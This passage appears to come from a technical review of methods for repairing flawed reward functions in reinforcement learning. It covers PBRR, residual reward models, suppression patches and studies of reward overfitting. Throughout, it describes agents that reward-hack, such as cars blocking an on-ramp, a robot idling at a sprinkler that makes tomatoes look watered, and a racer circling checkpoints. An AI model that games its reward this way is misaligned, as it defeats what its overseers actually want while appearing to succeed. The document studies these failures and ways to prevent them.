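Noisy judgements complicate the idea of a plausible patch. No reward can agree with two contradictory judgements, and a reward that reproduces an overseer's mistakes fits the evidence too well. A plausible patch should instead fit the evidence about as well as the true reward would, which means disagreeing with the overseer on some comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that their repair method eventually yields a policy no worse than the reference, but the proof assumes judgements without noise.

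Tests can also be wrong, especially if people did not write them. Tests generated from the faulty program can require the bug. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a calculator subtracts instead of adding when the first number is 10, so a generated test passes only if 10 plus 8 gives 2. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models had written to close loopholes in coding tasks and found that 61.9% of them failed on the known correct solution.

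So noise does not cleanly separate the two fields. The more useful difference is that the audit could find the bad tests by running them on a correct program, whereas overseers of a reward seldom have a known best behaviour to check their judgements against.

### Errors that do no harm

Reward repair has a looser standard to meet than program repair, because a reward only has to make training produce the right behaviour, while a program has to give the right answer for every input that someone might use. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the column of the example where training finds D, the patched reward still gives A a value of 1 instead of 0, but this error doesn't change the outcome of training.

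Larger errors can be harmless too. Suppose the developers had lowered both A and C to 4. Training would have picked D, whose value is 5, even though the reward still ranked A above B, contradicting the overseers' only judgement. So a reward that fails a valid comparison can still produce the best policy, whereas a program that fails a valid test can't be correct. But this works only when D is possible. On a crowded day with no gaps to merge into, training would choose A or C over B.

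Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter when developers train a language model with policy gradient methods. These methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, each output y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

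π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward of the model's outputs.

This makes two kinds of error mostly harmless. If an output's reward is wrong but below the starting average, the output generally loses probability anyway, so the error rarely matters unless the output was really the best one. If the model hardly ever produces an output, π(y) is tiny, and a wrong reward for it has little effect. However, the guarantee for rare outputs weakens as training continues, because the proof covers only outputs below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. An exploit that nobody has seen may therefore be harmless in a short run but not in a long one.

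Some reward errors even help. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the model starts by producing the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time (these two figures are invented). The average reward is then about −0.82. The mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.62, or 0.16, while the best output's grows at only 0.001 × 1.82, or 0.0018, so the model stalls on the mediocre output. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. When they wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the model went straight to the best one.

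Through the same mechanism, a bad output with a middling reward can stall training, even though its reward is too low for the policy to settle on it in the end. A patch that lowers an exploit's score to a middling value could therefore leave the policy stuck near the exploit for a long time.

These proofs cover a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the ideas by training four small language models, each with 13 different reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred output higher. An adjusted measure, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if the rejected outputs score below the model's average, usually predicted the language model's improvement better. But its correlation with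 the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A patch is plausible because it agrees with judgements, and this evidence suggests that such agreement is a weak predictor of the policy that training will produce.

A reward that looks more accurate can also train a model less well. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked better. Whether an error in the reward helps can also change during training. *FAPO* (Ding et al., 2026) lets a model learn from solutions that pass the check despite flawed reasoning, because these are useful shortcuts early on, and then gradually shifts training towards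 sound reasoning. Patching that fault at the start of training might therefore slow the model's learning.

### Rewards that fit one training setup

A patch is correct only if training on it turns out well, so its correctness depends on the training as well as the reward. Reinforcement learning researchers have also used "overfitting" for this problem, in which the reward fits a particular algorithm or group of settings, regardless of any judgments about behaviour.

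The best policy can depend on a setting such as the discount factor γ, which determines how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.5 now or a reward of 1 in ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.90, so the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.8 it is worth 0.11, so the agent should take the 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies rewards that researchers infer from observed behaviour. It proves that many ways of inferring them do not guarantee that the reward will still favour the right policy if the discount factor or the way the environment works changes, even slightly.

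The main experiments on this kind of overfitting are from 2023. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call a combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. Let M be the true measure of success at the task. A reward r₁ overfits to a context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁ in D₁) > M(r₂ in D₁), but M(r₁ in D) < M(r₂ in D)

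where D is the wider range of contexts and each M is an average over training runs.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rankings barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean identical rankings). With one reward function, agents averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger over a whole training run at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8.

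Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The most extreme function averaged 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference remained but was smaller, as one would expect after selecting the widest of many gaps. The scores also add up success over the whole of training, so a reward function gets a low score if agents are slow to learn the right behaviour from it. Some of the variation between contexts is therefore in how fast agents learn rather than in their final behaviour.

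Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for the same task. The participants had an hour and also chose the algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions each, and half of them said at some point that they had changed the reward after noticing an error, which is reward patching by hand. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that under at least one of three standard algorithms, a discarded function did much better than the submitted one. One participant discarded a function that averaged 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that averaged 1,031. The test is rather strict, since any discarded function could count against a participant under any of the three algorithms.

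The study's other result is closer to overfitting on judgements. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants submitted a reward that was wrong for some layouts. One reward gave 0.5 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far away, the optimal policy was to stay by the water and go hungry. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants made only about four attempts each, so many may never have seen the hardest layout.

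All of this comes from one small task, so the percentages should not be applied to the reward models that companies train today. The concern has lasted, though, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) lists reward overfitting among the drawbacks of designing rewards by repeated training runs. How well a repaired reward works can also depend on the length of training, which Booth and colleagues did not vary. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' environments, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

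Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search program for the trial and error. In another grid world, agents received the task's own reward plus a bonus, set by twelve numbers, for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing a door. An evolutionary search tried 120 versions of the bonus on two tasks, with three training runs per task, and scored each version by the agents' average success rate during training. The three best versions scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on new runs with the same algorithm and tasks. The drop is consistent with the search having picked versions that had lucky runs. However, Metoyer did not test this explanation, and the best versions from a purely random search scored higher on new runs.

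Metoyer then tried the chosen bonus on a task that the search had not used. The average success rate was 0.46, against 0.004 with the task's reward alone, so by this measure the bonus had generalized, though only 4 of 20 agents learned the task fully. On one of the original tasks, Metoyer then added an action that gave agents the whole available bonus at once. The success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents had reached without any bonus. The search could not have selected against this exploit, because the action did not exist in any of its training runs.

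## Repairing a reward from comparisons

Developers who cannot write the missing part of a reward by hand can try to learn it. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction from comparisons between runs. In simulated tasks, policies trained on the repaired rewards usually came close to the best available, though in one task much longer training eventually made them worse. These results make PBRR the strongest case so far for learning a patch from judgements.

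*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sorts existing remedies for reward hacking into those that correct the reward, those that keep the proxy but restrain training, and those that involve people directly. PBRR corrects the reward using evidence from people.

### The correction and the loop

The repaired reward is r_proxy + g. The correction g is a neural network that assigns a number to each step based on the current situation s, the action a and the next situation. Any true reward can be written this way, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy. This form helps when g is simpler than the whole reward. In the traffic task, for example, g may only have to lower the reward for blocking the ramp, while the proxy still covers ordinary driving.

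At the start, g is zero everywhere. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy k times, and run the reference policy k times.
3. Ask overseers to compare every run of the first with every run of the second, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Refit g from scratch to all the comparisons collected so far.

In the first round, the trained policy exploits the original proxy, and the overseers see the exploit next to acceptable behaviour. In later rounds, training searches for behaviour that the patched reward still overrates, and the overseers judge what it finds. Qi and colleagues' reruns of GenProg with added tests worked similarly, but the kinds of edit GenProg makes probably could not express the right change. A neural network can express almost any change, so PBRR has the opposite difficulty of choosing among the very many corrections that fit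 the same comparisons.

### Why the correction mostly lowers rewards

The car from the earlier example merges in run A, with a return of 10, and blocks the ramp in run B, with a return of 12. The overseer prefers A. Raising A's return to 14 or lowering B's to 8 would each put A ahead by 2, so the two corrections fit the comparison equally well.

Raising A's return and lowering B's have different effects on the next round of training. If A came from the reference policy, raising its return makes the reference policy's behaviour score higher under the proxy than any alternative, and the new policy will tend to copy it. Lowering B's return does not change the rest of the proxy's ranking, so training moves on to the behaviour ranked next highest.

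Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted the second effect, and they built it into the quantity that fitting minimizes:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry term, which is small when the repaired reward makes the overseers' choices probable.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)², where g(A) is the total correction over run A.
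- L⁻ covers the remaining pairs. It is the average of g², but only for the run that the overseers preferred.

The proxy ranks A and B wrongly, so L⁻ applies to them. Raising A by 4 adds 16 to L⁻, while lowering B by 4 adds nothing, so fitting lowers B. The L⁺ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right, which is roughly what the passing tests do in program repair.

Lowering the proxy's reward is a sensible default if the proxy is optimistic, meaning it never rates a step below its true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most cases in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking involve over-optimistic rewards. In one, a racing agent circles through the same checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. Because the assumption of optimism can fail, both weights shrink as evidence accumulates. Each equals 10 divided by the number of collected pairs on which the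 proxy and the overseers agree, so 100 such pairs give a weight of 0.1 and 1,000 give 0.01.

A patch that only lowers rewards resembles the program patches that only deleted code, nearly all of which were wrong. But while a program has nothing to replace a deleted feature, a policy that loses an exploit is trained again, and training searches for another behaviour. Whether that behaviour is good depends on the rest of the proxy.

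### Four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which the proxy is known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | What the proxy leads to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Automated cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low, because the proxy omits their political cost | Imitates governments' real decisions | 6,241 |
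| Glucose | A patient with diabetes gets cheap treatment that harms their health | Imitates a few runs of a standard insulin controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato gridworld | A robot stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Learned in a layout with fewer tomatoes | 361 |

A program, instead of people, made each comparison from the true reward, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated overseers compared whole runs of 100 to 300 steps, except in the glucose task, where the researchers cut each 5,760-step run into three.

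The numbers of comparisons overstate how much behaviour the overseers sampled. The 361 comparisons in a round come from only 38 runs, 19 of each policy, and the 6,241 in the pandemic task come from 158. A real overseer would still have to make hundreds or thousands of choices per round, unless ranking the runs were an adequate substitute.

The researchers compared PBRR with five other methods. One was Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, which leaves the proxy unchanged and penalizes the policy for straying from the situations that the reference policy visits. Two methods learned a whole reward from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two, again with and without the penalty, used the residual reward model from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). Like PBRR, this model adds a learned correction to the proxy, but it fits the correction with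 L_pref alone and does not need a reference policy.

After two rounds, PBRR scored well above every other method in three of the tasks, but in traffic it only matched the method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every other method in every task, and its policies were much better than the reference policies. Penalizing policies for straying from the reference policy worked less well, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength, which developers could not do in practice. A policy that stays close to a poor reference policy will also perform poorly.

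These results first came from three training runs per method. The researchers later added six more for each method and task, though mostly with fewer rounds, and averaged the middle five of the nine. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each rival in at least one round. That is a lenient test, since any one of several rounds could satisfy it. But from the second round on, PBRR's average was at least as high as every rival's in all four tasks, and no rival was ever significantly better.

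PBRR was also steadier than the other methods in traffic, the pandemic task and the gridworld. Some of those methods reached similar scores with enough comparisons, but their scores dropped in a later round. Researchers can pick out the good rounds if they know the true reward, but developers without it would have to guess when to stop.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose PBRR's settings, such as the learning rate and network size, using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward, which developers would not have. They did the same for the methods that learn a reward from scratch, so the methods can still be compared fairly, but the scores may be higher than a developer would get.

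### The tomato gridworld

The gridworld is small enough to show how the other methods went wrong. A robot moves around a board with nine tomatoes and earns true reward the first time it visits each one. The proxy adds a reward for visiting the sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered, so the best policy under the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The right correction cancels the reward at the sprinkler and changes nothing else. The reference policy visits only three tomatoes, on the left of the board.

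The residual reward model, like PBRR, began with a policy that headed for the sprinkler. Its overseers then compared runs of that policy with each other. Three tomatoes lay on the way, and the overseers preferred runs that visited more of them, so the fitted reward for those three squares went up. The next two policies headed for the same squares. The robot never went to the upper half of the board, where there were more tomatoes.

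Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the method kept correcting the one region its own policy visited. Its comparisons were also unlikely to expose the real fault. If the robot heads for the sprinkler in every run, comparing runs mostly shows which route there is better, and the overseers never see a run in which the robot ignores the sprinkler.

PBRR failed in a different way when the researchers removed the L⁺ and L⁻ terms. The overseers nearly always preferred the reference policy's runs, so the standard loss inflated the reward along that policy's path, even though its behaviour was mediocre. The patch removed the exploit, but the robot learned to visit the same three tomatoes as the reference policy and did not explore the right-hand side of the board.

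Learning a reward from scratch produced a third error. After about 1,800 comparisons, the data included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. The learned reward was given whenever the robot stood on a tomato, instead of only on the first visit, so the robot stayed on one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. With more comparisons, the policy improved and then got worse again.

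All three methods drew a reasonable conclusion from their comparisons, then trained a policy that behaved differently from the sampled behaviours. PBRR avoided the third error because it never had to learn the value of a tomato. The proxy already rewarded only first visits, and the L⁺ term protected that part of it.

### Why residual rewards worked on robots

The failure in the gridworld is surprising, because Cao and colleagues had reported very good results with residual rewards on robot tasks. They start from what they call a prior reward, r⁰, and learn a residual r′:

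r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The residual network receives the prior's value as an input. Its output lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much it can change the reward at each step, so the prior has to be on a similar scale.

For a simulated robot arm that presses a button or opens a door, one prior was the negative sum of two distances, from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. Policies trained on such priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but reached 100% with a learned residual. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the policies succeeded in 95% of trials after 800,000 training steps. Policies trained with PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward from comparisons without a prior, never succeeded. On two easier tasks, the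 final difference was only five percentage points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the method did well here because the priors already led the robot towards the goal. An arm rewarded for moving its hand towards a button will sometimes press it. The policy's own runs then include successes and near misses, and comparing them provides the information that the gridworld runs lacked.

One of the less successful priors supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5, to write a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. The reward it wrote summed terms for forward speed, upright posture and height, so a walker that stood still could get half of the maximum reward. Learning was slower with this prior than with a cruder one that only penalized leaning over, because the residual first had to cancel the reward for standing still.

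Other results fit less well. When the researchers reversed the sign of the distance prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button, the residual reward model still reached 100% success. Cao and colleagues explain that the network learned to treat low values of the prior as good and so corrected the reversal. This is plausible, because a reversed prior contains as much information as the original. But the method also worked with a prior made of random numbers, which contains none, so there it must have learned the task from the comparisons. It had up to 5,000 of them for pressing a button, and PEBBLE could learn much of the task from comparisons alone. On another task, however, the reversed prior made learning slower than having no prior.

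The two sets of experiments also collected comparisons differently. Cao and colleagues asked for 50 comparisons between short, 50-step clips every 5,000 steps while the robot was still learning, so their comparisons covered both clumsy early attempts and more competent later ones. In the gridworld version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues finished training a policy before they sampled complete runs from it. The gridworld result is therefore good evidence against sampling only from a finished policy that exploits the proxy, but weaker evidence against residual rewards as their inventors use them.

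The robot experiments also include the only test of either method with real people. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons between clips of a robot arm opening a window, and the residual reward model learned faster from these comparisons than PEBBLE did. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true return, because movements that score well can look clumsy. PBRR has been tested only with simulated overseers, whose errors follow exactly the model that PBRR uses to interpret their choices.

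People's errors could matter a good deal. When Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the simulated judgements at random, policies with the distance prior still succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 16.0% for a comparable method without a prior. With 15% reversed, the rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%. A decent prior evidently protects against some bad judgements, but the protection weakened quickly as errors increased. For PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise only in the gridworld. A slight increase did no harm, but results worsened when the noise was high enough to reduce the overseer's chance of judging a comparison correctly from, for example, 90% to 75%.

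### What the guarantee covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy trained on the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy:

J(π, R) ≥ J(π_ref, R)

The proof uses the regret of a run, which is how much its actions cost, in total, compared with the best available actions. Regret can be measured under the repaired reward or under the true one. The argument goes like this:

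1. Policy π is optimal for the repaired reward, so each of its runs has zero regret under that reward. No run of the reference policy can have less.
2. The repaired reward agrees with the overseers about every pair of runs that they compared.
3. The overseers judge by true regret. So under the true reward, too, no run of π has more regret than any run of the reference policy.
4. A policy's average regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return. The gap for π is therefore no larger than the gap for the reference policy.

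Steps 2 and 3 rely on strong assumptions. The overseers must compare every run that either policy could produce, without error. They must also judge by regret, whereas the simulated overseers in the experiments judged by total reward because regret took too much computation. The fitted reward must reproduce all of their judgements, which amounts to assuming that the patch is plausible. Training must find the exact optimum. π must be the same policy as in the previous round, since otherwise the overseers have not yet compared its runs with the reference policy's. If the policy kept changing from round to round, the theorem would never apply.

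Two corollaries follow. First, the repaired reward no longer leads to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because under their definition hacking occurs only if the optimized policy does worse than the reference policy. The second corollary uses a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which two rewards are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. This definition is demanding when it covers a large set of policies, but here the set contains only π and the reference policy.

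So the theorem does not compare π with any third policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a small example, in which a policy makes one choice among four outcomes and the reference policy always chooses outcome 3. The values in this table are invented to fit their description.

| Outcome | True value | Proxy | Proxy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
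| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Training on the proxy picks outcome 1. The overseers prefer outcome 3, so PBRR lowers the reward for outcome 1, and training then picks outcome 4. The overseers prefer outcome 4 to outcome 3, and the reward already ranks them that way, so PBRR has nothing to correct. It stops at outcome 4, which has a true value of 3, although outcome 2 is worth 5. The proxy's reward for outcome 4 is too high, but a comparison with outcome 3 cannot reveal that.

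The patch is plausible and passes the theorem's test, but it overfits. The proxy in the table is optimistic throughout, so the overfitting does not come from violating the assumption of optimism. With a better reference policy, one that chose outcome 2, the overseers would have seen that outcome 4 was worse.

In a companion example, outcome 4 really is the best, and the same first comparison leads straight to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues extend this case to any number of outcomes, n. If the proxy's first choice is bad and its second choice is the best, PBRR needs one comparison. Comparing outcomes at random takes n/2 comparisons on average before the proxy's first choice comes up, or 50 for 100 outcomes. As in the on-ramp example, the result depends on what the proxy ranks second.

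A fuller version of PBRR can get past such stopping points. It keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. When comparing the optimized policy with the reference policy would provide too little information, it compares the two listed policies about which it is most uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this version's total shortfall over T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

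But the proof requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features, and nobody can compute the list for a reward that is a large neural network. The four main experiments therefore used the simpler version. The researchers tested the fuller version for 50,000 rounds in three random environments, each with six states and 729 policies. The shortfall did grow more slowly than √T, but only because they set the method's margin of uncertainty well below the value in the proof. With the proven value, the method would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible time.

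### What repair needed

PBRR did better in the experiments than its main theorem guarantees, so the theorem can't explain its success. The remaining tests suggest that the success comes from the proxy reward, the choice of which runs to compare, and the way the loss limits changes to the proxy.

The proxy has to contain information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the gridworld's proxy with a randomly initialized neural network, PBRR no longer came close to the best policy. They suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. The failure fits how the loss works. Lowering one bad behaviour after another in the proxy's ranking helps only if there is good behaviour further down, and a random ranking puts good behaviour near the top only by luck.

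An informative proxy may still set some rewards too low. The researchers gave the robot a proxy that penalized it for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR eventually got close to the best policy but needed more comparisons, as expected, because its loss discourages raising rewards. In traffic, they removed the part of the true reward that rewards speed, and PBRR repaired the resulting proxy with one round of comparisons.

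The third case, from the pandemic task, uses an optimistic proxy, although the PBRR paper presents it as another pessimistic one. It cut the penalty for critical illness to a twentieth, and a smaller penalty can only raise the reward. The evidence that PBRR can handle pessimistic proxies therefore comes from two tasks.

The runs being compared need to contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the residual reward models PBRR's loss but kept those models' way of choosing runs. In every task except traffic, the models still needed more comparisons than PBRR to do as well. The researchers then changed PBRR's choice of runs instead, making half of its comparisons between two runs of the optimized policy. This worsened early results in the gridworld and the pandemic task and later results in the glucose task, although the final pandemic scores were higher than without the change.

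But the reference policy doesn't have to be good. PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialized one. The reference policy seems to help because it visits states that the optimized policy avoids.

The proof offers a possible reason. It shows that every run of the repaired policy is at least as good as the reference policy's best run. A policy that acts at random will very occasionally do everything right, so if overseers could see all of its runs, the repaired policy would have to be the best possible. In practice they saw between 19 and 79 runs per round, so this argument can't fully explain the result, but it suggests why the variety of a reference policy's runs could matter more than its skill.

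Changes to the reward have to be restrained. With both extra terms removed from its loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower in all four tasks. Removing only one term hurt performance in just two tasks. Removing L⁺ did more harm in the pandemic task, and removing L⁻ did more harm in the glucose task. A similar idea was less successful in program repair, where trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest change that passed the tests did not reduce overfitting. One likely reason is that PBRR's loss limits where the correction may act and in which direction, whereas trimming limits only its size.

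Even when all of these conditions held, how well a repaired reward worked could depend on how long the developers trained on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the finished rewards for traffic, glucose and the pandemic, using different random starting points. These policies performed close to the best possible. With much longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the glucose policy eventually got worse.

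The researchers advise training on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as during the repair. In their experiments they kept that number fairly small to save time, because PBRR has to train a new policy in every round. Within that number of steps, the overseers had seen and judged whatever the optimized policies found to exploit. The glucose policy got worse only after it had trained for longer than in any round of the repair, when it could reach behaviour that no overseer had compared with anything.

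## How far a local correction reaches

A correction learned from judgements also changes the reward for behaviour that nobody judged. In PBRR, the extent of that change depends on how the network g generalizes, and no setting controls it directly. Other methods let developers choose a distance, and the patch lowers the reward for the judged case and everything within that distance of it. Its effect therefore depends on how the developers measure distance.

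In the traffic controller example, overseers have rejected behaviour A, in which the car stops on the ramp permanently. The developers want a patch that also covers C, in which the car creeps along at walking pace, but not D, in which it waits for a gap and merges. If they compare behaviours by the car's lowest speed on the ramp and D involves a brief stop, D is closer to A than C is, so a patch wide enough to cover C also covers D. If they compare behaviours by time spent on the ramp, C is close to A and D is far away, so a patch can separate them. The overseers' judgement is the same in both cases, and only the representation, meaning the numbers that describe each behaviour, differs.

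### Patching a frozen reward model

In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) leave a learned reward model frozen and subtract reward around states that a checking program has flagged. They call these corrections suppression patches.

The reward model is MoE-GUIDE, which comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data*. It consists of a few autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input to a handful of numbers and then try to rebuild the input from them. These autoencoders train only on states from demonstrations of a task, so they usually rebuild familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. If L is the error in rebuilding a state, the reward for that state is

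exp(−s × (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where L_min and L_max are thresholds and s sets how steeply the reward falls. The fault is that autoencoders can also rebuild some states that no demonstration contained. In the 2025 experiments, a loose threshold let a simulated four-legged robot collect nearly all of this reward while doing badly at its task.

Building a patch takes five steps:

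1. A search program samples states and looks for ones with a high reward. When it finds a flaw, it samples more densely nearby.
2. A verifier checks whether each of these states breaks a given rule.
3. For each confirmed flaw, the method places a patch at the state's latent vector, the handful of numbers to which an autoencoder compresses it. For the four-legged robot, 111 numbers become 10.
4. The severity of the violation sets the patch's width and strength.
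5. A regression test computes how much reward each demonstrated state would lose. If any state loses reward, the method narrows the patch and tries again. It rejects the patch if the width falls below a minimum.

The patched reward for a state is then

r = r₀ − λS, limited to the range from 0 to the maximum reward

S = sum over all patches of α × η × exp(−d² / 2σ²), or 1 if the sum is larger

where r₀ is the original reward and λ a scale. For each patch, d is the distance from the state's latent vector to the patch's centre, σ is the width and η the strength. The weight α is the share that the patch's autoencoder has in rebuilding the state.

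Suppose there is one autoencoder and one patch, with r₀ = 0.9, λ = 1, η = 0.8 and σ = 0.5. At the patch's centre, the reward falls to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10. At distance 0.5, the exponential is 0.61 and the reward is 0.41. At distance 1, the exponential is 0.14 and the reward is 0.79, so the patch has little effect. Doubling the width σ to 1 lowers the reward at distance 1 to 0.41.

### Choosing the width

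An invented example shows how the width can affect training. Overseers have judged one exploit. An unseen variant lies at distance 1 from the exploit, a good behaviour lies at distance 1.5, and a mediocre behaviour is too far away for the patch to matter.

| Behaviour | Distance | Unpatched | Width 0.5 | Width 0.75 | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged exploit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
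| Unseen variant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Good behaviour | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mediocre behaviour | far | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training picks | | either exploit | variant | good | mediocre |

The narrow patch is an incomplete fix, because training moves to the variant just outside it. The widest patch takes so much reward from the good behaviour that the mediocre behaviour earns more, which is a regression. A width of 0.75 works, but it can't be inferred from the judgement of the first exploit.

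If the good behaviour were at distance 1 and the variant at 1.5, no patch width would rank the good behaviour above the variant, because the variant starts with the higher reward and the patch would always subtract more reward from the good behaviour.

The regression test cannot determine the right width either. The software ignores a patch where the exponential is below 0.001, which is beyond 3.72 widths from the centre. If the good behaviour is among the demonstrations, it keeps its full reward only if the width is at most 1.5 / 3.72, or about 0.40. At that width, the variant keeps a reward of 0.86 and training selects it. Strictly protecting known good behaviour therefore leaves the fix incomplete. A second patch, centred on the variant, could solve this if the search finds the variant and the verifier flags it.

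### A verifier that only knows the demonstrated range

In the main experiments, the verifier finds the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations for each number in the observation, sometimes adding a margin. It flags a state if any number falls outside its range.

This rule misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Malomgré and Simoens motivate their method with a walking robot whose reward model also rewards an odd stationary pose. A walking robot's joints pass through many angles, and it usually starts from rest. Every angle and speed in a stationary pose could therefore fall within the demonstrated range, in which case the verifier would accept it.

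The rule also flags states that may be fine. The demonstrations for HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots, had an average return of 7,582, while trained policies reached about 10,000 or more, with or without patches. Policies that score so much higher than the demonstrations probably run at speeds outside the demonstrated range. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that a flag does not show that a state is unsafe or that its reward is wrong.

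### Returns in simulated robots

The researchers trained policies for five standard robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using each task's own reward plus the learned reward. The table gives the policies' average return on the task's own reward, which serves here as the true reward. For the last column, the researchers applied the range rule directly at every step instead of using patches.

| Robot | Task reward only | Learned reward added | Learned reward with patches | Learned reward with range rule |
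|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 | 342 | 341 | 352 |
| Hopper | 3,459 | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 2,807 | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

Patching raised the average return by 389 points for Walker2d, 445 for HalfCheetah and 842 for Ant, and made no real difference for the other two robots. However, each average comes from five training runs that varied a lot. Even the largest gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

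The patched column also reports only the best patch variant for each robot, which favors patching. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried five levels of strictness on each robot. Only 6 of the 25 combinations beat the unpatched reward, five for Walker2d and one for Hopper, where the margin was four points. Varying the maximum number of patches from 200 to 1,000 produced no statistically significant gain for any of the four robots tested. The evidence that these patches improve training is therefore weak.

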